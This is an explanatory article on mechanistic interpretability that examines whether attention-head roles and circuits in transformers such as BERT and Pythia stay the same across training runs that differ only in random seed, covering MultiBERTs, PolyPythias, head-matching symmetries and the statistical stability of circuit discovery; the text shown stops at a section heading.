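# How attention head roles and learned circuits vary between training runs that differ only in random seed

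## What a random seed changes in a transformer, and how heads are compared between runs

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes predictions from them using numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them after each batch of text to improve the predictions. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in this process, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. A run is the full training of one model from scratch with one seed.

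Two runs that differ only in their seed usually produce models that predict text about equally well but have different weights. The models may also differ in how they work inside. This possibility matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by analysing its internal computations. Researchers in this field often study a single copy of a model because training more copies is expensive. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ask whether two teams that train the same architecture on the same data end up with the same attention heads. If they don't, an explanation that one team extracts from its model may apply only to that model.

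### What an attention head does

Inside a transformer, each token has a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the list has 768 entries, and the model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, according to the model card of EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model turns the sum into a probability for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It works as a communication channel because later layers can use whatever earlier layers have added.

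Attention heads are the parts that move information from one token's position to another's. The computation has four steps:

1. The head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives each position a query, a key and a value.
2. It takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at that position and at every earlier one. A large result means a good match. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one. (Models of the BERT type, which fill in missing words, also score later positions.)
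3. It averages the values, weighting each by its share.
4. It multiplies this average by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

The table of shares is the head's attention pattern. It has a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. If $A_{ij}$ is the share that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, then the head adds

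$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices. The query and key matrices appear only inside $A$. So they determine where the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what the head copies and in what form.

Transformers are usually described as concatenating the results of all heads in a layer and multiplying them by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the outputs. This additive structure causes much of the difficulty in comparing runs.

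### Two heads working together

A circuit is a set of model components and the connections between them that together carry out a task. One of the best-understood circuits in language models needs only two heads. The text "Mira Voss opened the door, and Mira" illustrates it. If each word is one token, the obvious next token is "Voss", even if the name never appeared in the model's training data.

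The first of the two is a previous-token head, which attends mostly to the token just before the current one. At "Voss", it attends to "Mira" and writes to the residual stream, so that the vector at "Voss" also encodes that "Mira" came before it. The second head, in a later layer, is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. At the second "Mira", its query matches the key at "Voss", because that key encodes that "Mira" came before. The head therefore attends to "Voss", and its value and output matrices raise the probability that "Voss" comes next.

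The induction head's keys have to contain the previous-token head's output, and heads in the same layer cannot use each other's output, so the circuit needs at least two layers. This fits the finding by Elhage and colleagues that small attention-only models developed induction heads only when they had two or more layers. When they gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right places, which knowledge of common word combinations could not explain.

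When the residual stream contains positional information, a model can also build an induction head by a second method that uses the positions themselves. Two models might therefore both have induction heads but produce them with different circuits, which complicates comparisons between models.

How does one find such heads in a new model? For previous-token heads a simple score will do. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, calls them 1-back heads and computes, for a head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens,

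$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1),$$

which is the average share of attention that goes to the preceding token. A head with a score of 1 attends to nothing else. The score describes the attention pattern only, and as Trott notes, the right pattern is necessary but not sufficient for showing that a head has the corresponding function. The usual further test is ablation. Researchers remove a component's output, for example by setting it to zero, and measure how much the model's behaviour changes.

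### What the seed controls, and what it does not

Starting weights are the most obvious source of randomness. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) retrained the language model BERT 25 times, drawing the initial layer weights from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, with the tails cut off. This procedure does not assign a particular job to any head in a layer.

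The seed also changes the data order, and it can change the training sequences themselves. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained small Pythia models with nine new seeds per size. Their software shuffles whole documents and then packs them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. A new seed puts different documents next to each other, so each run trains on sequences that don't appear in the other runs. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore prefer the term "batch composition".

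Some training programs also use dropout, which switches off a random subset of the network's internal signals at each step. A seed usually controls all of these sources of randomness, but only if the code passes it to every random number generator. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, the seed set the starting weights and dropout but never reached the component that shuffles the data. All three runs in each group therefore saw the same batches in the same order, so the variation between them doesn't include the effect of data order.

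Hardware is harder to control. Computers round after nearly every arithmetic operation, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of addition, which differs between chips. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish deterministic computations, which give the same result every time on the same machine and software, from reproducible ones, which also give the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. An ordinary processor, an Nvidia graphics chip and an Apple one each produce a different sequence of random numbers from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters in which they fixed the order of every sum and computed each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, so that others can replay any training step exactly. Such exact replay is unusual. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026)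 summarises the guidance for PyTorch, a widely used training library, as guaranteeing repeatability only on a given platform and software version.

Rounding differences during training can change the finished model about as much as different starting weights do. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained small image classifiers 100 times for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed. Whether they varied the starting weights, the data order or only the low-level graphics-chip operations, pairs of finished models disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of test images. Changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows produced nearly as much variation as varying all the sources together. Setting a seed doesn't control the low-level operations. Researchers can only switch off their randomness, which in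 this case reduced speed by about 15%.

The effect of randomness depends on when it enters training, though it is less clear how much. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a partly trained network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both under identical conditions. A small change to a single weight early in training reliably made the copies diverge, but the effect faded rapidly when the change came later. Summers and Dinneen, however, found that runs varied almost as much when randomness began only after 50 of 500 passes through the data as when it was present from the start. The results may differ because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change.

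An accident in the Pythia models suggests that something similar happens in transformers. Besides the runs in which everything varies, EleutherAI released 160M-parameter "data-seed" runs, in which only the data order should differ from the original, and "weight-seed" runs, in which only the starting weights should differ. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared the earliest saved versions of these runs with the original Pythia-160M and found that the data-seed runs were as described, but the weight-seed runs had the same starting weights and data order as the original. The weight-seed runs are therefore repeats of the original run with some disturbance, yet by the end of training their weights were about as far from the original's as those of the data-seed runs. Studies that used the weight-seed models to isolate the effect of starting weights therefore failed to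 do so.

Better-controlled comparisons indicate that neither the starting weights nor the data order dominates the effect of the seed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark scores of models with 1.3 billion parameters still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) paired the starting weights of each of ten seeds with the data orders of the other nine, which gave ninety new runs, and measured how well each model generalised after further training on a task. A seed's original score had almost no correlation with the average score of its starting weights under other data orders (−0.12), or of its data order with other starting weights (0.02). The paper takes this as evidence that the combination matters, but one run per combination isn't enough to separate the effect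 of a particular pairing from the instability that Summers and Dinneen describe.

In comparisons of heads between runs, a different seed normally changes both the starting weights and the data order, and uncontrolled hardware noise adds some variation.

### Why "layer 3, head 1" means nothing across runs

Papers on circuits refer to heads by layer and index, such as layer 3, head 1. This identifies a head within one trained model, but the index doesn't help match heads between runs.

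A layer's attention output is a sum over its heads, so the order of the heads does not affect it. Renumbering the heads in a layer of any trained transformer, and moving each head's four matrices along with it, does not change what the model computes. This is called the permutation symmetry of attention heads. A layer with 12 heads has 12!, or 479,001,600, possible numberings, so a model with 12 such layers has about $10^{104}$ equivalent versions from head numbering alone.

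All heads in a layer draw their starting weights from the same distribution, so any renumbering of the heads at the start is just as probable as the original. Training from the renumbered start on the same data would produce the same model with its heads renumbered. If two independent runs of a model with 12 heads per layer each develop exactly one previous-token head in layer 3, the chance that both have it at the same index is 1 in 12, whatever the data or the rest of the architecture. Runs that share their starting weights, such as the data-seed versions of Pythia-160M, are an exception. Each head index has the same starting weights in every such run, so a shared index could be informative.

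Layers can't be freely reordered in this way. Layer 4 receives what layer 3 has written, so swapping two layers generally changes the computation. An induction head of the kind described above can't be in the first layer in any run. When a role appears in the same layer in several independent runs, that is a finding about the architecture and training that needs an explanation, unlike a shared head index.

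Could one ignore the numbering and compare the weights of heads directly? A further symmetry gets in the way. The attention scores depend on queries and keys only through their dot products. If one doubles all of a head's queries and halves its keys, the scores stay the same, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) spells out. More generally, let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ be a head's query and key matrices, in the convention where the token's vector stands on the left. For any invertible matrix $M$, one can replace them with $W_Q M$ and $W_K (M^{-1})^\top$, and

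$$(W_Q M)\,\bigl(W_K (M^{-1})^\top\bigr)^\top = W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top .$$

The query and key matrices can look completely different while every attention score is identical. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes the same freedom for the value and output matrices, and notes that some position encodings restrict the freedom for queries and keys. Rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, rule out most choices of $M$ but still allow doubling one matrix and halving the other.

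A head is therefore most naturally described by two products, query times key and value times output. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that every weight change that leaves a multi-head attention layer's function unchanged consists of renumbering the heads, applying such invertible matrices within each head, or both. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also treats the two products as the canonical form of a head.

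Even the products can't be compared directly between independent runs. They operate on the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues point out that its coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Entry 200 of the vector in one run therefore doesn't correspond to entry 200 in another.

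Attention patterns avoid all of these problems. When two models are given the same sentence, the rows and columns of every attention pattern correspond to the same tokens in both. Bali and colleagues therefore match heads by comparing the patterns of a head in one run with those of every head in the same layer of another run, and keeping the best match regardless of its index. This method compares where heads attend, but not what their value and output matrices do with the information, so two heads with the same pattern could write quite different things into the residual stream.

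### Five ways in which two heads can correspond

It is unclear what "the same head" in two models should mean if the index can't be used to match heads and the weights are hard to compare. Trott proposes five answers, borrowing from neuroscience, where researchers classify cells across animals even though no two brains are wired identically.

Heads in different models can correspond in five ways. At minimum, they correspond in function, meaning that each model has a head that does the job in question, wherever it sits. They correspond in position if they sit at a similar depth, either in the same layer or at the same fraction of the way through the network. They correspond in timing if they form after the models have trained on a similar amount of text. They can also have similar relations to other components, as when an induction head in each model depends on a previous-token head in an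 earlier layer. Finally, their weights can form similar geometric configurations. This is the hardest correspondence to test because, given the symmetries above, a researcher first has to remove all the weight differences that don't affect what the model computes.

Two heads can match on some of the five criteria and not on others. For example, a role might appear in every run at nearly the same point in training but in different layers, which is roughly what Trott found for previous-token heads in Pythia. On this view, only function has to match for two heads to count as the same, while the other four criteria add detail and strengthen the case. Induction heads may well match between runs on several criteria, partly because text repeats itself and continuing a repetition directly improves the predictions a model is trained to make.

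### Strong and weak universality

The wider hypothesis behind such comparisons is universality, the idea that models trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents internally. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share underlying principles, but each implements them in features and circuits that are partly arbitrary.

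If one run has a previous-token head in layer 2 that feeds three induction heads in layer 5, strong universality predicts that a run with a different seed will have the same circuit, apart from the numbering of the heads. A second run with a single induction head, or with a different mechanism for copying repeated text, would count against strong universality. Weak universality allows both, as long as the new mechanism follows the same principles. A second run that copied repeated text by a method with nothing in common with the first would count against weak universality.

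Whether two models share a circuit depends on how finely the circuit is described. A great many models will have some head that continues repeated text, but no two independent runs will have the same individual weights. Neither observation decides between the strong and weak forms of universality, so it helps to specify along which of Trott's five lines a claimed correspondence is supposed to hold. Chughtai and colleagues could run a sharper test on toy networks because they could list every solution in the family that the networks draw on, and their results favoured the weak form.

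Under strong universality, researchers could study one run carefully and catalogue circuits that apply to every similar model. Under weak universality, one run can reveal the general principle, but researchers still have to examine each other model to find which heads implement it.

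## MultiBERTs: 25 retrained BERT models, and how to tell seed effects from measurement noise

Deciding between strong and weak universality requires several runs of the same model. Sellam and colleagues released 25 such runs of BERT as the MultiBERTs. Thousands of papers had already reported findings about BERT, mostly from a few public copies, and the new runs let researchers check which of those findings hold for the training procedure in general.

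All 25 models are BERT-Base, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and represents each token as a 768-entry vector. Each model trained on books and English Wikipedia for two million steps, with 256 sequences per step. Only the starting weights and the order of the data differed. Few research groups could afford 25 such runs, each of which took about 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU v2 chips.

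Sellam and colleagues also released 28 intermediate checkpoints, or copies of the weights during training, for each of five runs. They saved one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and one every 100,000 steps after that. Only the final weights are available for the other 20 runs, so researchers can use just five runs to study when a head forms.

### How far the models disagree

To use BERT for a task, researchers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples. Fine-tuning also involves random choices, so two fine-tuned models can disagree even if they started from the same copy of BERT. Sellam and colleagues therefore compared pairs of models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed with pairs that differed in both the pre-training and fine-tuning seeds. The difference between the two agreement rates measures how much disagreement the pre-training seed adds.

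| Task | Agreement, same pre-training seed | Agreement, different pre-training seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| The same question, misleading cases (HANS, negative) | 88.3% | 81.9% |
| A similar task with little training data (RTE) | 74.3% | 73.0% |

The largest gap is on HANS, a test set in which shared words suggest the wrong answer. For example, "the doctor paid the actor" doesn't imply "the actor paid the doctor". Accuracy on these cases varied by nearly 20 percentage points across pre-training seeds, although the same models agreed on about 90% of ordinary examples. On RTE, by contrast, models disagreed on about a quarter of the examples, but nearly all of that disagreement came from fine-tuning. Someone who compared only one fine-tuned copy per seed could easily mistake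 it for an effect of pre-training.

Sellam and colleagues also tested for gender bias. They trained small classifiers on top of each BERT to identify whom a pronoun refers to, then measured how strongly the answers correlated with the real share of women in 60 occupations. Accuracy hardly differed between seeds (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

Sellam and colleagues tested whether this spread came from BERT or from the classifiers. There were five classifiers per BERT, so they averaged each set of five and found a spread of 0.11 between the averages. Averaging random sets of five, regardless of which BERT each score came from, gave a spread of only 0.05, so the pre-training seed did matter. But some of the apparent differences between seeds were noise. When they trained 25 classifiers on each of five BERTs, four of the five moved closer together, and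 only seed 1 stood clearly apart.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure, the Multi-Bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates how uncertain a result is by repeatedly resampling the existing data with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The Multi-Bootstrap resamples the seeds and the test examples at the same time.

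Suppose there are $n_s$ trained models and $n_x$ test examples, and let $\ell_{ij}$ be the score of model $j$ on example $i$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The quantity of interest is the average score over all the seeds one could have used. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $n_s$ seeds from the list with replacement, and let $B_j$ be the number of times seed $j$ comes up.
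2. Draw $n_x$ test examples with replacement, and let $A_i$ be the number of times example $i$ comes up. Every model in the sample gets the same examples.
3. Recompute the average score:

$$\hat{\theta}^{*} = \frac{1}{n_s\, n_x}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x} A_i\, B_j\, \ell_{ij}$$

4. Repeat this many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000) and read off the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

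Drawing seeds and examples separately matters because the scores aren't independent. Ten models that each answer 1,000 questions produce 10,000 scores, but a hard question is often hard for all ten, and a weak model does badly on many questions. Treating the scores as 10,000 independent observations would make the interval far too narrow.

The same method can test an intervention, such as ablating a group of heads. If a researcher applies the intervention to each model, the versions with and without it share a seed, so each draw should include both. The difference between them then cancels out whatever made that seed unusually good or bad. If the two groups of models come from separate training runs, their seeds can't be paired, so the researcher should draw seeds from each group separately.

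In an example with invented numbers, a team ablates some heads in one model and tests it on 1,000 sentences. The model now gets 60 sentences wrong that it used to get right, and 20 right that it used to get wrong, so accuracy falls by 4 points. Resampling the sentences gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.3 to 5.7 points, so the effect looks certain.

The team then repeats the ablation in four more models, and the five drops in accuracy are 4, 3, 1, −1 and −2 points, where a negative drop is an improvement. The average is 1 point. Resampling the five seeds alone gives an interval from −1 to 3, and the average drop is negative in about 15% of the samples. Resampling the sentences as well makes the interval slightly wider. The first interval was correct, but it applied only to the first model.

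Leaving out either source of uncertainty can change a conclusion in practice. Sellam and colleagues tested a method for reducing gender bias that swaps the pronouns in some of the training text. Training each existing BERT for 50,000 more steps on the altered text lowered the bias correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001 in the paired test). Training new models on the altered text from the start lowered it further, to 0.19, but the strength of the evidence for this second gain depended on what was resampled. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would accept as strong evidence, while resampling only the occupations gave 0.053 and resampling both gave 0.132.

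The method has limits that matter for comparing heads. Its guarantee holds for large numbers of seeds and examples. With only five seeds, a bootstrap understates the seed variance of the average by about a fifth. The method also estimates the average over seeds, not the range of results to expect from the next run. An average of three induction heads per model could mean three in every run, or six in half of the runs and none in the rest.

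The number of seeds limits how confidently we can say that a role appears in every run. If a role appears in all three runs tested, it could still be missing from up to 63% of all possible runs, at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit falls to 45% if the role appears in all of five runs, and to 11% if it appears in all of 25.

### What researchers found inside retrained BERTs

Most studies of these models' internals used far fewer than 25 of them. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) used the five runs with checkpoints. They trained probes for nine language tasks. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's vectors. Each probe identifies a subspace, the set of directions in the vector space that carry the information for its task.

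Probes performed similarly on all five runs, and the most useful information was at similar depths, but the subspaces were very different. For the same task, the angle between subspaces from runs with different seeds was always above 80°, where 90° means that they have nothing in common. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues retrained the early part of each run from the same starting weights on slightly different text, the angle to the original was only about 60°. They concluded that the starting weights affect how a model represents information more than small changes in the data do.

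These angles are weak evidence that the runs represent parts of speech differently, because the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Two runs could use the same representation but in different directions. Two random directions in a space with 768 dimensions are typically about 88° apart, so angles above 80° are close to what we would expect even if the models differed by little more than a rotation. Runs with the same starting weights also start with the same coordinates, which could explain much of the smaller angle. The agreement on depth doesn't have this problem, because the layers are in the same order in every run. By contrast, Trott found that previous-token heads in Pythia vary in position, though a probe that pools information from all layers could easily miss the movement of a single head.

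*Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) compared the outputs of attention heads in the same layer of two MultiBERTs. Some heads in one model correlated strongly with heads in the other, but often at a different index, as permutation symmetry predicts. The paper then averaged the weights of separately trained models, which normally ruins the result. Pairing similar heads before averaging did less damage than pairing heads by index or matching individual features without keeping each head intact. This suggests that a head is a sensible unit to match between runs, although a strong correlation between two heads doesn't show what either one does.

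*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to studying head roles. It examines heads that attend between grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. For each type of grammatical relation, Chen and colleagues picked the head whose strongest attention most often linked the right words. They then computed the share of words that these heads linked to the correct partner.

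They trained three BERT models of their own with different seeds. In all three, the score jumped at about the same point in training, as the loss fell steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. After the jump, the score was more stable in some runs than in others. The five MultiBERTs with checkpoints were consistent with this, but their scores had already levelled off by step 20,000, the first saved checkpoint, so they can't show whether the jump came at the same point.

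Chen and colleagues also computed the final score for all 25 MultiBERTs. Models with a higher score did not have a lower loss, and they were no better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But models that Chen and colleagues trained with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words failed to develop the more complex grammatical abilities. Both results would make sense if all 25 MultiBERTs have enough of this kind of attention that the remaining differences between them don't affect grammar. A lack of correlation across seeds is therefore weak evidence that a head role is unimportant.

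Apparently no one has catalogued the head roles in all 25 models. Chen and colleagues scored all 25, but their score is a single number per model. It is based on the best head for each relation, wherever that head is in the model, so it doesn't show which layers the heads are in or how many heads share a role.

A full catalogue of head roles would have to cover 3,600 heads across the 25 models. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) shows how one could be built, using statistical tests to assign BERT's heads to roles such as attending to nearby words, grammatically related words or the special tokens that separate sentences. Many heads pass more than one test, especially in the middle layers, so a catalogue would need to allow several roles per head. Applying such tests to every MultiBERT would show which roles appear in all 25 and how much the number and position of the heads in each role vary.

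### One model can yield many circuits

Methods for finding circuits add another source of noise, because they give different results even on the same model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They studied circuits made of edges, which are connections from one component's output to a later component's input.

To score an edge, a researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted version, for example with a name changed. The researcher then runs the normal prompt again, but replaces the signal on that one edge with the signal from the corrupted prompt. If $Y(x, m)$ is the model's output measure for prompt $x$ when the edge carries signal $m$, the score of edge $e$ is

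$$S(e) = Y\bigl(x,\, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\bigr) - Y\bigl(x,\, M_e(x)\bigr),$$

where $M_e(x)$ is the signal that the edge would carry on prompt $x$. The scores are then averages over many prompts, and the circuit consists of the edges with the largest ones. Testing every edge like this is slow, so researchers usually estimate the scores from gradients, with a family of methods known as edge attribution patching.

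Méloux and colleagues applied these methods to GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The models had to complete a sentence with the right name, choose a verb form that agrees with its subject, or name a year later than a given one. For each model and task, the researchers drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement and searched for the circuit again on each one. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases.

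They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. The averages over all models and tasks were:

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
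| Resampling with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The model was the same throughout, so all the disagreement came from the choice of prompts and the method. Some of it reflects real variation in how the model handles different inputs. Even the exact scores in GPT-2 Small, computed without the gradient shortcut, often had a standard deviation across prompts of around half their mean. With the shortcut, it often exceeded the mean.

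Oddly, resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did. One possible reason is that drawing with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so each search uses less varied data. If so, 0.561 may be pessimistic for a researcher who uses a full dataset.

The method's settings also mattered. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and one found a circuit whose Jaccard index with the most typical of the seven was only 0.086. These circuits had between 10 and 33 edges, so a few borderline edges can change the index a lot. The index also counts every edge equally, so circuits that look unstable could still share a stable core of important edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average Jaccard index of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable.

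### Certified Circuits

One response is to keep only the parts of a circuit that still appear when the data changes. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a procedure that can be used with any existing discovery method. The procedure deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, runs the discovery method on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. It then keeps an edge if it appears in more than, say, 90% of the resulting circuits, and rejects it if it is absent from more than 90%. For anything between, the procedure makes no decision and leaves the edge out of the final circuit.

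Anani and colleagues prove that, with 99.9% confidence in their experiments, none of the firm decisions would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to $r$ examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor .$$

Here $\tau$ is the voting threshold and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting an example. With a threshold of 0.9 and a deletion probability of 0.95, $r$ is 9. In GPT-2 Small, these settings gave a circuit for the name task with 58% fewer edges than the ordinary method's circuit, and both circuits got every test prompt right. But the guarantee requires deleting most of the examples. The dataset had 100 prompts, so a typical search used about five of them, and an edge that matters only for some kinds of prompt is unlikely to get enough votes to be included.

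Anani and colleagues also report that their circuits are stable "across random seeds", with an average overlap of 0.973 on an image-recognition task. The seed controlled which examples the procedure deleted, and they ran the procedure 40 times without retraining the network. The result therefore shows that the procedure finds consistent circuits in one network, but not whether a second network trained from another seed would contain the same circuit.

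### What a comparison between runs has to control for

An unstable method for finding circuits can make identical models look different, so a comparison between runs needs a baseline from repeated searches within each model. Suppose circuits from two seeds have a Jaccard index of 0.55 after their heads are matched. If repeated searches in a single model give about 0.56, there is no sign that the two models differ. If they give 0.95, the 0.55 is good evidence that the models differ, provided that the matching is sound.

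Matching heads between runs also inflates their measured similarity, because the best match among 12 heads will be more similar than a randomly chosen pair even when no head has a true counterpart. This bias affects any measure built on best matches, including the head stability score that Bali and colleagues use for GPT-style models. A safer approach is to choose the matches on one set of sentences and measure similarity on another, and to check how high the score gets for heads that should not correspond, such as those in untrained models.

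The prompts, the settings of the discovery method and the amount of training also have to be the same for every run, whether the models are MultiBERTs or PolyPythias. Otherwise a difference between runs could come from one of these instead of the seed. The number of independently trained models limits what a study can show about retraining, however many heads or prompts it covers, because even a thousand resampled datasets tested on one model give evidence only about that model.

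## Pythia retrained with ten seeds: when attention heads form, and where

The MultiBERTs can show which head roles exist in finished models, but their checkpoints are too few and start too late to show much about when the roles appear. The PolyPythias cover this early period. Van der Wal and colleagues trained five sizes of Pythia (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) nine more times each. With the original runs, that makes ten seeds per size and fifty runs in total.

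Every run trains for 143,000 steps, each on about 2.1 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English documents. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one before training, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. Most of the heads described below form between steps 512 and 2,000, where the only checkpoint is at step 1,000, so when two runs seem to develop a head at the same time, the true timing could differ by a factor of nearly two.

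### Separating starting weights from data order

Each of the new seeds changes both the starting weights and the batch composition, so a difference between two runs could come from either. The three data-seed runs of the 160M model change only the data. The three weight-seed runs actually repeat the original, so no run in the release changes only the starting weights.

The mislabelling undermines one published comparison. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates how much different kinds of text contribute at each stage of training. It finds that the broad pattern holds across seeds, and suggests that data order may cause somewhat more variation than starting weights. But it used the mislabelled runs to measure the effect of starting weights, so it actually compared the effect of data order with that of small disturbances during training.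 The result therefore provides little evidence about starting weights.

Some indirect evidence suggests that starting weights leave a lasting trace. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* studies how one model can pick up a preference from another model's unrelated output. The experimenters trained a "teacher" to favour a certain animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" on those numbers. They counted how often the student gave the animal a higher probability than every student in a control group did. They added two more models to compare different starting weights with the same data order.

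| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The preference transferred far more easily when the two models had the same starting weights, even though both had since trained on 300 billion tokens in different orders. This suggests that the data-only runs are not fully independent of the original. The same experiment had a different result on OLMo, another family of open models, where 37% of students exceeded every control when only the starting weights were the same, and 48% did when only the training text was the same. These experiments measured the transfer of a preference, not the roles of attention heads. The head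 studies below all use the ordinary seeds, which change both the starting weights and the data order.

### Agreement between seeds peaks early and then falls

Before looking inside the models, it helps to know how differently they behave. Van der Wal and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions and compared each run's answers with those of the original run. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

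$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their choices were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

On two sets of science questions, kappa rose to about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end. If there are four options and the models use them equally often, a kappa of 0.7 means two models agree on 77.5% of questions, and 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Each run's answers at step 1,000 agreed with its own final answers at a kappa of only about 0.5, and this figure rose steadily after step 10,000.

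It may seem strange that the models agree less once they know more. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early agreement is an artefact, because all the models start out with the same wrong answers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, support a similar explanation with a finer measure. They took five of the seeds at each size and compared the probabilities that the models assign to every possible next token, at 4,662 positions in text held back from training. The difference between two models $p$ and $q$ at one position is their Kullback-Leibler divergence,

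$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $s$. It is zero if the models assign identical probabilities. Averaged over positions and pairs of seeds, it goes through four phases:

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing: all tokens are about equally likely |
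| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | To use the context |
| 2,000 onwards | Rises slowly, at least in larger models | To make better use of context, including earlier text |

The models first converge on how common each token is, since there is only one right answer. Once they start to use the preceding words, their predictions diverge, although each model keeps getting better at predicting text. They differ most on rare words and on content words such as nouns and verbs, and agree much more on words like "the" and "of". The larger models slowly converge again, but the smallest never do, and their final predictions differ about as much as those of untrained models.

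Fehlauer and colleagues also point out that the slow return begins around the time induction heads form, and suggest that these heads might stabilise training. The only evidence is this timing, and many other things change at that point in training.

These disagreements don't show that the seeds have different circuits, because two models with the same circuits could also disagree a lot. Models this small do no better than chance on the harder benchmarks, and even on easier questions a slight difference in probabilities can change which answer is most probable.

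### What the probes show

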